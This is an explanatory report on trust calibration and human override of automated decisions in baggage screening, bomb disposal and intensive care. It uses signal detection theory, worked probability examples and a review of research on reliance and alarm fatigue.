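# How human operators check and override machine decisions in baggage screening, bomb disposal and intensive care

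## What the operator and the machine each do in the three settings

At an airport checkpoint, a scanner marks part of a suitcase as a possible explosive. In bomb disposal, a robot carries cameras and tools to a suspect package so that people can keep their distance. In intensive care, a bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's blood pressure falls below a limit. In each setting, a person can accept, check or overrule the machine's output. Because machines and people both make mistakes, this arrangement helps only if the person catches the machine's errors without rejecting too many of its correct results. That depends partly on trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do.

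In this report, an agent is a machine that turns data into a judgement or an action. Agents range from simple alarm algorithms to robots that plan their own movements. The operator is the screener, bomb technician, nurse or physician who works with the agent. Operators validate an agent's output when they check it against other evidence before acting, and they override the agent when they act against its output or take control from it.

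Researchers have often studied such work as command and control, which means directing people and machines towards a goal under time pressure. The term is military, and air defence is a standard case, but a checkpoint has the same features on a smaller scale: a supervisor, a team, several devices, incomplete information and a queue.

Supervisory control is a narrower idea. In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs a control loop in which it measures a process, compares the result with a target and makes corrections. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) gives the home thermostat as an early example, and notes that the operator can rejoin the loop by switching to manual control. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics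 Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Intensive care staff do most of these tasks when they use a mechanical ventilator. They decide how much breathing support the patient needs, enter the settings, watch the readings and work out why an alarm has sounded. If the machine fails, they ventilate the patient by hand. An X-ray alarm fits the definition less well because it controls nothing, and the screener supervises only its judgements.

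### A cabin bag

A bag enters the scanner on a belt. Older machines produce X-ray images from one or a few angles. A computed tomography (CT) scanner spins around the bag and combines hundreds of images into a three-dimensional one, according to *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, a page by Smiths Detection, which sells such scanners. Explosives detection software then analyses the image for suspicious materials, while newer prohibited-item detection software also recognises shapes, according to *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) by CASRA, a Zurich research centre that also supplies training software for screeners. When either program finds something suspicious, it can put a frame around that part of the image.

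The screener searches the image and decides whether the bag is harmless or needs a secondary search. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes officers making this decision within seconds. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) summarises an experiment that gave each of 112 screeners 15 seconds per bag. Fatigue also limits how long screeners can work. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (European Commission, 2015), a screener facing an uninterrupted flow of images should normally stop after 20 minutes and review none for at least the next 10.

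In secondary search, staff typically test the bag for traces of explosive and search it and its contents by hand. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes two common procedures that airports use when a bag sets off an explosives alarm. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the marked area and may dismiss the alarm without opening the bag. In the other procedure, every bag with an alarm goes straight to secondary search. The screener then cannot overrule the machine at the screen, and staff judge the bag at the search table instead, where they have better evidence but take longer over each case.

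A wrong alarm leads to a search that delays the passenger and takes staff time, while a missed bomb or weapon could lead to the loss of an aircraft. Real threats are so rare that screeners would almost never see one in ordinary work. Airports therefore insert stored images of prohibited articles into the images of real bags and send testers through with simulated threats. According to Huegli and colleagues, this raises the share of bags with an apparent threat to about 2–4%.

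### A suspicious package

Bomb disposal reverses the usual division of labour, because the technician makes most of the judgements and the robot mainly lets them handle the package from a distance. The basic robot is a wheeled or tracked vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm. After police have cleared the area, the technician drives it to the package from a safe position, inspects the package through the cameras and may place an X-ray panel behind it. The technician then decides whether the object is harmless and whether to move it, open it or break it apart with a device such as a high-pressure water jet. If the robot cannot do the job, a technician may have to walk up to the package in a protective suit.

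Under direct remote control, the operator commands the robot's every movement, so there is no machine decision to override. The robot makes decisions once it can do part of the task itself, such as working out how to move its gripper to a point the technician has selected. In *Introduction to AI Robotics*, Murphy (2019) distinguishes manual control, shared control, traded control and autonomy. In shared control, the human and the robot work on the same task at the same time, while in traded control they take turns. An operator who has not been controlling the robot may have lost track of the situation by the time they need to take over. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

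The technician usually has more time than a screener, minutes or hours, unless the device has a timer or somebody can trigger it from a distance. The technician can also make more kinds of error. Mistaking a forgotten suitcase for a bomb closes a station and destroys somebody's luggage, while missing a real bomb can kill. Even when the technician judges the object correctly, a clumsy movement may set off the device and destroy the robot along with any evidence. Teams accept the loss of a robot to keep the technician away from the blast.

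### A patient in intensive care

Sensors on and in the patient's body feed a bedside monitor, which compares heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and other readings with limits that staff can adjust. When a reading crosses a limit, the monitor sounds an alarm. The nurse has to recognise, assess and confirm the alarm, usually by looking at the patient and the sensor as well as the screen. The nurse may then treat the patient, call a physician, fix a loose connection or silence the alarm.

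*Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* sorts the causes of false alarms into three groups. Some are clinical, as when a patient coming off a ventilator takes a deep spontaneous breath and exceeds the volume limit. Others are technical, such as a disturbance in the signal when the patient moves. The third group arises when a nurse is handling the patient or the equipment. The nurse at the bedside can often recognise this last kind at once, but a colleague in another room hears only the sound.

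The same study cites estimates that a nurse responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift and that this takes 35% of working time, while only 5–13% of alarms lead to a clinical response. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, cites a range of 85–99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant. An alarm for a low reading can be correct even if the patient needs no treatment. Counting it as false makes the monitor look less accurate than it is, though the alarm still interrupts the nurse.

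Prediction software estimates risk over a longer period by combining many measurements. For example, it may estimate the risk that an infection will become life-threatening over the next hours. The software is meant to warn staff early, so a warning may come before the patient looks any worse. This makes the warning hard to check, because staff cannot disprove a forecast by looking at the patient, as they can spot a detached sensor. They do have time to order tests or ask a colleague, which they lack when a heart stops.

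A missed deterioration delays treatment and can be fatal. A false warning takes up staff attention and sometimes leads to unnecessary tests or drugs. After repeated false warnings, staff may respond late or stop responding. With this danger in mind, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) used video to study how nurses in a neonatal unit responded to critical alarms (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*).

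### Four outcomes of an alarm

There are four possible outcomes when a machine checks for a threat. The alarm can sound when a threat is present (a hit) or absent (a false alarm), and it can stay silent when a threat is present (a miss) or absent (a correct rejection).

In an experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners saw 384 test images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The researchers set the simulated explosives detector to raise an alarm for 75% of the bombs (its hit rate) and 9% of the images without a bomb (its false alarm rate). Before any screener looked, the detector would therefore have flagged about 12 bombs, missed about 4 and raised about 33 false alarms.

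| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb in the image (16) | 12 hits | 4 misses |
| No bomb in the image (368) | 33 false alarms | 335 correct rejections |

The detector was right on 347 of 384 images, or 90%. A detector that never sounded would have been right on 368, or 96%, but would have found no bombs. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an alarm when threats are rare, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate have to be reported separately.

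The hit rate and the false alarm rate rise and fall together. As Sterchi and colleagues point out, a person who calls every bag suspicious has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, each bag yields some amount of evidence for a threat. Harmless bags yield less on average than dangerous ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the decision-maker has to set a threshold somewhere in the overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless bags. The same trade-off applies to the alarm limits on an intensive care monitor, and to a bomb technician deciding how suspicious a package must look before the team treats it as live.

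The four terms apply to the machine, to the operator and to the two together. A detector may miss a bomb that the screener then finds, or flag one that the screener lets through, so a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes the detector, the screener or both together.

### Stages and degrees of automation

"Automated" can describe quite different parts of a job. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The three settings divide the stages in this way:

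| Stage | Cabin bag | Bomb disposal robot | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Scanner produces the image | Cameras and sensors, which the technician aims | Sensors measure continuously |
| Analysing | Software marks suspicious areas; the screener also searches | Mostly the technician | Monitor compares readings with limits; prediction software estimates risk |
| Choosing | Screener, or a fixed rule that sends alarmed bags to search | Technician | Nurse or physician |
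| Acting | Staff search the bag | Robot moves on the technician's commands, or plans some movements itself | Mostly staff; some devices act on their own |

The model's degrees of automation are based on a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At the next three, it offers options, narrows them down or suggests one. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. Above that, it acts and then informs the person, or does so only on request. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person.

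Checkpoint alarms rank low on this scale when the screener can dismiss them. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* classes them as diagnostic automation, a low-level type that supports the operator through alerts. A rule that sends every alarmed bag to secondary search raises the degree of automation at the choosing stage, even with the same detector. In intensive care, the degree of automation varies widely within one room. The monitor only alerts staff, while a ventilator may both sound an alarm and start giving breaths when the patient stops breathing.

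Critics object that the scale has a single dimension, on which more automation must mean less human control. That is often untrue at the first stage. A CT scanner, for example, automates more of the imaging than an older machine but gives the screener a better view, which makes it easier to contradict the software. In 2000, Sheridan also expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels. The levels are more useful for describing arrangements than for ranking them.

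### Frankfurt Airport in 2026

Fraport, which runs Frankfurt Airport, began using automatic prohibited item detection systems (APIDS) there in January 2026, according to Bielby's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* (2026). Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* calls this a first in Europe. The software runs on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals and marks items that passengers may not carry. Security staff make the final decision on what to do about them.

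The German Federal Police certified the system after several months of joint testing in live operation. Fraport names Smiths Detection as the maker of the scanners but does not name the software. *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints* (Dharma, 2025) reports that Smiths Detection's own product had received German approval shortly before, under the first of three planned European standards and additional national requirements. Fraport says in its announcement that the system makes checks more precise and efficient but gives no hit or false alarm rates, so readers cannot judge from it how often staff will need to overrule the software.

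How much freedom staff have in making the "final decision" depends on the type of alarm. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), staff must resolve a prohibited-item alarm to the screener's satisfaction, so a screener can look at the marked object, recognise it as harmless and let the bag go. After an explosives alarm, staff must screen the bag again by an additional method. The regulation exempts equipment installed before July 2023 from this requirement, but only if airports use it without prohibited-item software. On that wording, if an airport adds the software to an older scanner, its screeners can overrule the new prohibited-item alarms but can no longer dismiss explosives alarms at the screen. The regulation also allows the software to analyse images in place of a screener, so airports could show staff only the images with alarms.

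## What it means for trust to be calibrated

Whether letting screeners dismiss alarms improves security depends on when they do it. Researchers usually study this question in terms of trust, but in everyday speech "trust" can mean an opinion about a machine, the act of using it, or the quality that makes it worth using. Studies of automation need separate terms for these because any one can change while the others stay the same.

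### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of trust, but many use the one in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Both conditions are necessary, so a screener who can see for certain that a marked object is an umbrella has no need to trust the detector, and neither does a trainee sorting practice images when nothing depends on the result.

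Reliance is a behaviour, in which the operator follows an agent's output instead of overriding it. To connect the attitude of trust with reliance, Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to actions. A nurse may believe that a certain oxygen sensor often slips, and therefore distrust its alarms and intend to finish with another patient before responding. But the nurse may still go at once if a physician is watching. Because circumstances can break the sequence at any step, Lee and See treat trust and reliance as different things.

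An agent's trustworthiness is its actual ability to serve the operator's goals in a given situation. Lee and See sort the evidence for it into performance (what the agent does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For an explosives detector, performance includes its hit and false alarm rates, and process includes its analysis of materials. A screener who knows that its purpose is to find explosives will not assume that a bag contains no knife because the detector raised no alarm. Trust that rests on only one kind of evidence tends to be fragile. A screener who knows only a detector's recent record may lose confidence after a few errors that someone who understood the machine would have expected.

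### Calibration, misuse and disuse

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's ability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

Trust can match ability on average and still be wrong in most particular situations, so resolution and specificity also matter. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. An operator has poor resolution if they trust two detectors almost equally when one is right 60% of the time and the other 95%. Specificity is how closely trust reflects differences between parts of a system (functional specificity) and changes over time (temporal specificity). A nurse with high functional specificity may trust a monitor's heart rate alarm more than its oxygen alarm. With high temporal specificity, the nurse also trusts the oxygen alarm less while a colleague is turning the patient.

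These terms describe attitudes. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had proposed terms for the behaviour that may follow from them. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead an operator to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

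Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and write that these alarms often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They also call it abuse when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. If hospital managers switched on every available alarm and left nurses to sort them out, that would be abuse in this sense, and the nurses' disuse of the alarms would stem from the managers' decision.

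Operators' trust in a machine does not always match how they use it. A screener facing a long queue may dismiss alarms from a detector they trust. A technician who distrusts a robot may still send it, because the alternative is to walk up to the package. A bad result does not prove misuse, because anyone who follows an agent that is right 90% of the time will sometimes be wrong, even when nothing in the case gave a warning. Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, case by case. This standard is useful for assessing performance over many cases but harsh for judging a single decision.

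### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways an operator can depend on an alarm system. Compliance means doing what the system indicates when it raises an alarm. Reliance on silence, which Meyer calls "reliance", means acting as if all is well when there is no alarm. A nurse who hurries to every alarm but also checks on each patient every few minutes shows high compliance and low reliance on silence.

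Complying too readily with an agent's alarms leads to needless searches and treatments, while relying too much on the absence of an alarm lets through whatever the agent missed. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the simulated detector missed about 4 of 16 bombs, and a screener who examined only the images it marked would have missed them too.

The simplest measures are two rates:

- Compliance rate = alarms the operator acts on ÷ all alarms
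- Rate of reliance on silence = silent cases the operator treats as safe ÷ all silent cases

These rates are easy to misread, because an operator who never noticed the alarms would still "comply" with some of them by chance. A better method compares the operator's decisions with those they make without the agent. Signal detection theory supplies a measure of the operator's threshold, c, calculated from the operator's own hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

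c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower c means that the operator is readier to call something a threat. The two responses are then shifts in this threshold:

- Compliance = c without the agent − c when the alarm sounds
- Reliance on silence = c when the agent is silent − c without the agent

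Suppose a screener working alone finds 80% of threats and wrongly flags 20% of harmless bags, which gives a threshold of 0. On images with an alarm, the same screener finds 93% of threats and wrongly flags 42% of harmless bags. The threshold falls to −0.64, so compliance is 0.64. On images without an alarm, the screener finds 69% of threats and wrongly flags 12% of harmless bags. The threshold rises to 0.34, so reliance on silence is 0.34. A compliance of 0 would mean that the alarm did not change the screener's threshold, and a reliance of 0 would mean the same for the absence of an alarm.

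How far an alarm should move the threshold depends partly on its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. In practice, operators respond to the errors they encounter. Patton (2023) explains in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while misses make people less willing to rely on silence. False alarms can also weaken reliance on silence.

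### Questionnaires and behaviour

Because trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. Researchers have people rate an agent, for example on how reliable or predictable it seems, or measure their general inclination to trust. This inclination is fairly stable. Lee and See report that when people took the psychologist Julian Rotter's test of trust in other people twice, seven months apart, their scores correlated at 0.56.

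A person's stable tendency to trust machines may be a poor guide to how they use them. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured complacency towards automation with a questionnaire. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for people with low scores. If high scores meant careless monitoring, the high scorers should have detected fewer. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

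Researchers can instead infer trust from behaviour, most simply by counting how often the operator's decision agrees with the agent's output. This count can badly overstate how much the operator relies on the agent. Suppose an agent is right in 90% of two-way choices and an operator in 80%, their errors are independent, and the operator never looks at the agent's answers. They will still agree in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

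Some experimenters avoid the problem by having people decide first, then showing them the agent's answer and counting how often they change their minds. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may then stick to their first answer, and that in much real work people don't make a separate first decision. A screener, for instance, usually sees the image and the frame together.

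Agreement with the machine also doesn't show whether the operator checked anything. Two screeners may accept the same correct alarm, one after studying the marked object and the other without looking at it. To capture this difference, *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used eye-tracking data from a drone-monitoring task to estimate how far people relied on the AI system's messages. Where people look is better evidence of checking than their final answer, although a tired person can look straight at an object without taking it in.

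Trust questionnaires and behaviour seem to measure different things. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both reported trust and reliance on the agent, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Several causes are likely. Questionnaires often cover the agent in general, whereas each decision concerns one case. Researchers may also hand them out only at the end of a session, after trust has risen and fallen several times. Behaviour also depends on workload, time pressure and workplace rules, which may not affect what the operator thinks of the machine.

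### The argument for calibrating trust

The case for calibration has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator's trust in an agent guides how much the operator relies on it.
2. Reliance that fits the agent's ability leads to better decisions.
3. The operator's trust should therefore fit the agent's ability.

The low correlation is some evidence against the claim that trust guides reliance, but it does not refute it. A correlation across people shows whether those who trust an agent more also rely on it more, but not whether one person relies on it less after losing trust in it, which is the change a designer or trainer would hope to bring about.

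Patton's own experiments suggest that the premise holds only in a weaker form, in which trust is one of several influences on the use of automation and matters relative to self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people who trusted the automation more and had less confidence in themselves used it more. The same relation appeared when participants had to detect hostile ships, and in a further experiment with the ships, use of the automation also depended on how heavy people felt their workload was. A screener whose trust in a detector was perfectly calibrated would still override it too often if they overestimated their own eyesight.

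The claim that well-fitted reliance improves decisions looks almost true by definition, but it depends on what "fits" means.

### An agent that is right nine times in ten

Suppose an agent is right in 90% of two-way choices, such as "threat" or "no threat", both kinds of error are equally serious, and the operator cannot tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones. If the operator always follows the agent, 90% of the decisions will be right.

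An operator might instead try to match reliance to ability by following the agent 90% of the time and overriding it in the other 10%. If the operator chooses at random which answers to override, the share of right decisions is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%.

The first product covers good answers that the operator follows, and the second covers bad answers that the operator happens to override. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general formula. For an agent with accuracy p and an operator who follows a share A of its answers without being able to tell good from bad,

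expected accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p).

When p is above 50%, this rises steadily with A, so an operator who cannot tell good answers from bad should always follow the agent.

The result changes completely if the operator knows which answers to doubt. In 100 decisions:

| What the operator overrides | Good answers followed | Bad answers overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 0 | 90 |
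| 10 answers at random | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| The 10 bad answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 good answers | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The agent makes 10 errors in 100 answers. An operator who overrides 10 answers follows the agent in 90% of cases, but can be right in anything from 80 to 100 of the 100 cases, depending on which answers they override. Matching the agent's accuracy in this way is necessary for a perfect score but does little by itself. An operator who overrides more than 20 answers must reject more good answers than bad ones, and so will do worse than the agent alone.

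Suppose the operator can also judge the cases independently and is right in 80% of them. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases, and at least one is right in 98%. This is the argument for pairing a good agent with a weaker human, but 98% is only the most the pair could achieve. Out of 100 cases, the two agree in 74 and are right in 72 of those. They disagree in the other 26, where the agent is right 18 times and the operator 8 times. An operator who knows only these averages does best to side with the agent in every disagreement, which gives 72 + 18 = 90 right decisions, the same as the agent alone.

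To do better, the operator has to recognise some of the 8 cases. Suppose the operator overrides the agent in 9 of the 26 disagreements. If 6 overrides are correct, the total rises to 93, and if only 3 are correct, it falls to 87. An override is worth making when the operator is more likely than the agent to be right in that case.

Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because a dense laptop may hide an object from both the detector and the screener. If the operator were wrong in half of the cases the agent gets wrong, instead of a fifth, the ceiling would drop from 98% to 95%.

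Real operators working with a machine are often less accurate than the machine alone. Patton cites several experiments in which this happened because people did not recognise the machine's correct recommendations. Adjusting reliance to each case therefore improves decisions, but adjusting it only to the machine's average accuracy may not.

The conclusion that trust should fit ability needs the same correction. The agent's average accuracy gives the operator a sensible starting point, and trust with good resolution and specificity is closer to what is needed, but the operator also needs signs from the case itself. Some agents fail in recognisable circumstances, and operators can learn to doubt them there. Others fail just as often but at random, and then only independent evidence will help. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that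 an accuracy figure does not distinguish these two kinds of agent.

An agent that states its confidence may help the operator decide which answers to check, but only if it tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination and distinguish it from calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They measure discrimination by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent was more confident in the success. An agent that reported 90% confidence in every answer and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the operator choose which answers to check. Designers and trainers try to give operators better signs of when to trust an agent through explanations and practice.

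### Miscalibration as lost reward

If the aim is better decisions, researchers can measure miscalibration by what it costs. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, assign a reward to each decision and compare the total with the best total that was possible:

lost reward = sum of the best possible rewards − sum of the rewards obtained.

If each right decision earns one point and the agent is right 90% of the time, an operator who always follows it scores 90 points in 100 decisions. An operator who overrides 10 answers at random scores 82 on average, and one who overrides only the 10 wrong answers scores 100. Unlike plain accuracy, rewards can also weight errors by how serious they are, so that a missed bomb counts for far more than an unnecessary search.

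Henrique and Santos state that they measure only behaviour, so they count following an opinion as trusting it. They also calculate the loss in hindsight, against a perfect decision-maker. The 10 points lost by always following the agent therefore count as miscalibration even if no available evidence could have revealed the errors. The measure shows how much better the decisions could have been, but not how much of the shortfall was the operator's fault.

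They then built an indicator that advises, before each decision, whose opinion to follow. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses among options based on the circumstances and learns from the rewards. On data from earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions, following the indicator would have produced 10–38% more reward than the participants obtained. This is evidence that the cases contained usable signs of whom to believe. But the researchers did not test the indicator on people making live decisions, and an operator who received its advice would still have to decide when to trust it.

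A single score can also hide opposite faults. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an agent that is right 70% of the time and an operator who follows half of its answers at random, which gives 50% accuracy. One kind of explanation leads the operator to follow only 30% of the answers, all of them correct. Another leads the operator to follow 90% and override only correct ones. Both raise accuracy to 60%, but the first operator rejects far too many answers and the second accepts every error. The researchers propose reporting how often people follow the agent, along with a quality score that places the result between the worst (0) and best (1) possible for that rate of following. Quality scores should be compared with care, because an operator who overrides at random scores 0.5 in this example but 0.1 with the agent that is right 90% of the time, despite knowing equally little in both cases.

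Others estimate trust and trustworthiness separately and subtract one from the other. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions that makes this comparison during a conversation. It estimates the user's trust from their ratings and from whether they accept its answers, and its own trustworthiness from evidence that a human observer enters. If the gap passes a set limit, the system displays a warning. After 15 sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that comparing two summary numbers was a weak basis for intervening. For example, the estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the specific task, so it had the same defect as the judgment of an operator who knows only an agent's average performance.

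### When nobody can say what the right answer was

All of these measures require somebody to know which decision was correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied trust calibration in areas where nobody can know this. They use decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, whose options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, in which people may not know all the options or even what they want.

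Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong basis for the decision. Waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path. Benk and Sokol think following advice is only one strategy for dealing with uncertainty, and that calibration helps people judge that strategy but not choose among the others. They add that an AI system may change what its user wants, which would also change the standard for judging its advice.

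One reply is that the field needs a more exact theory. Guo and colleagues, for instance, define reliance using statistical decision theory, with known payoffs and a best possible decision for comparison. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only after someone has defined the problem. Their alternative is to judge how people reach a decision instead of how it turns out. They admit that this is hard to apply, since few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success. They also accept calibration as a useful aim for well-defined problems.

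Chiou and Lee (2023) make a related criticism in *Trusting Automation*. They argue that the effort to calibrate trust has neglected its relational side, and that more capable automation calls for a new approach. Lee co-authored the 2004 review and is one of the researchers who did most to establish the idea of calibrated trust.

These objections apply unevenly to the three settings. Whether a suitcase contains a knife is a small-world question that a search will answer. A bomb technician's choice between moving a package and breaking it apart is less defined, because it also depends on how much the team values evidence, property and a quick reopening of the station. In intensive care, staff can check whether a patient's blood pressure has really fallen, but whether to continue a burdensome treatment depends on what the patient would want, and no later measurement can show that a recommendation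 about this was correct.

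## How much an alarm should change the operator's mind

When a question has a definite answer, such as whether a bag contains a bomb, we can calculate how far an alarm should raise the operator's suspicion. The calculation uses the detector's hit rate, its false alarm rate and the prevalence of threats, which is the share of cases the operator sees that contain one. Prevalence matters most of the three at a checkpoint, and Parasuraman and Riley accused designers of leaving it out when setting alarm thresholds.

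### Sensitivity and threshold

For an experiment with airport screeners, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, simulated an explosives detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. Neither figure alone shows how good the detector is, because a lower threshold would raise both. Signal detection theory therefore separates the threshold, c, from sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which describes how well a detector or person can tell threats from harmless bags:

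d′ = z(H) − z(F)

d′ is the distance between the average evidence from dangerous bags and that from harmless ones, measured in standard deviations. For the simulated detector, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.07) is −1.48, so d′ is 2.15. A d′ of 0 is no better than chance, and a d′ of 5 is close to perfect.

A screener who, working alone, finds 84% of threats and wrongly flags 16% of harmless bags has a d′ of 2.0. This screener is slightly worse than the detector at telling threats from harmless bags, and finds more threats only by using a lower threshold.

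The formula assumes that the evidence varies as much among dangerous bags as among harmless ones. That is doubtful for X-ray images, possibly because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 security officers to call bags suspicious more readily, the officers' d′ fell, although a change of threshold should not have affected it. The researchers recommend reporting a second measure that allows for the unequal variation. Calculations with d′ are therefore only approximate for real screening.

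### From prevalence to predictive value

Bayes' rule shows how to update a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a threat is present divided by the probability that it is absent. If p is the prevalence, a share p × H of all bags contain a threat and set off the alarm, while a share (1 − p) × F are harmless and set it off anyway. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds after an alarm:

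odds of a threat after an alarm = p/(1 − p) × H/F

The same reasoning gives the odds when the detector stays silent:

odds of a threat after silence = p/(1 − p) × (1 − H)/(1 − F)

With the simulated detector, an alarm multiplies the odds that a bag contains a threat by 0.75/0.07, or about 10.7, and silence multiplies them by 0.25/0.93, or about 0.27. If 3% of bags contain a threat, the odds start at 0.03/0.97, or 0.031, and an alarm raises them to 0.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, here 0.33/1.33, or 25%. This is the detector's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true.

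The next table applies the same detector to 10,000 bags at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Threats | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Silent bags with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,200 | 900 | 616 | 59% | 3.5% |
| 3% | 300 | 225 | 679 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7.5 | 699 | 1% | 0.03% |

In the 2025 experiment, 12% of the images contained a bomb. At checkpoints, about 3% of bags contain any apparent threat, including tests. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) puts the share with real or simulated explosives at 1–2%, and at that prevalence only 10–18% of this detector's alarms would be true. Without the tests, explosives would be far rarer than in the table's bottom row.

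The detector is equally good in every row, but its alarms range from probably true to almost certainly false. An operator who learned in a training room how much to trust the alarms would trust them far too much at a checkpoint. The detector also misses a quarter of the threats at every prevalence, but as threats become rarer, an operator who ignores every bag that doesn't set off an alarm will see evidence that this is a mistake less often.

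### Why a calibrated operator may dismiss a true alarm

Suppose one bag in a thousand contains a threat, and an operator correctly believes that 99% of the alarms are false. In that sense, the operator's trust is well calibrated. But how the operator should respond to an alarm also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the standard rule for the best threshold. Evidence has a certain strength, measured by how many times likelier it is to come from a threat than from a harmless bag. If correct decisions cost nothing, the operator should call a threat when this strength exceeds

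β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

After an alarm, the operator should replace p with the detector's predictive value, which is the probability that a bag that sets off the alarm contains a threat. The operator should search the bag if the odds of a threat, calculated from that probability, are higher than the harm from a needless search divided by the harm from a miss.

Suppose the screener with a d′ of 2.0 wants to be right as often as possible, so that both errors count equally. Working with the simulated detector and following the rule exactly, the screener would dismiss 12% of the true alarms when prevalence is 12%, 33% when it is 3%, and 90% when it is one in a thousand. The screener examines every image as well as they can and gives each alarm its proper weight, but threats are so rare that "harmless" is usually the better guess.

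If a missed bomb instead counts as a thousand times worse than a needless search, the same screener, with the same beliefs, should dismiss only about 1% of the true alarms when one bag in a thousand contains a bomb. But they would also send 57% of the false alarms to be searched, or about 400 bags in every 10,000.

Operators learn from ordinary work how often alarms are false, but almost no screener will ever experience the consequences of letting a real bomb through. Screeners who learn only from experience may therefore judge correctly how likely an alarm is to be real, yet require too much evidence before acting on it. Making their trust in the alarm more accurate would not fix this, but telling them how to weigh missing a bomb against searching a harmless bag might.

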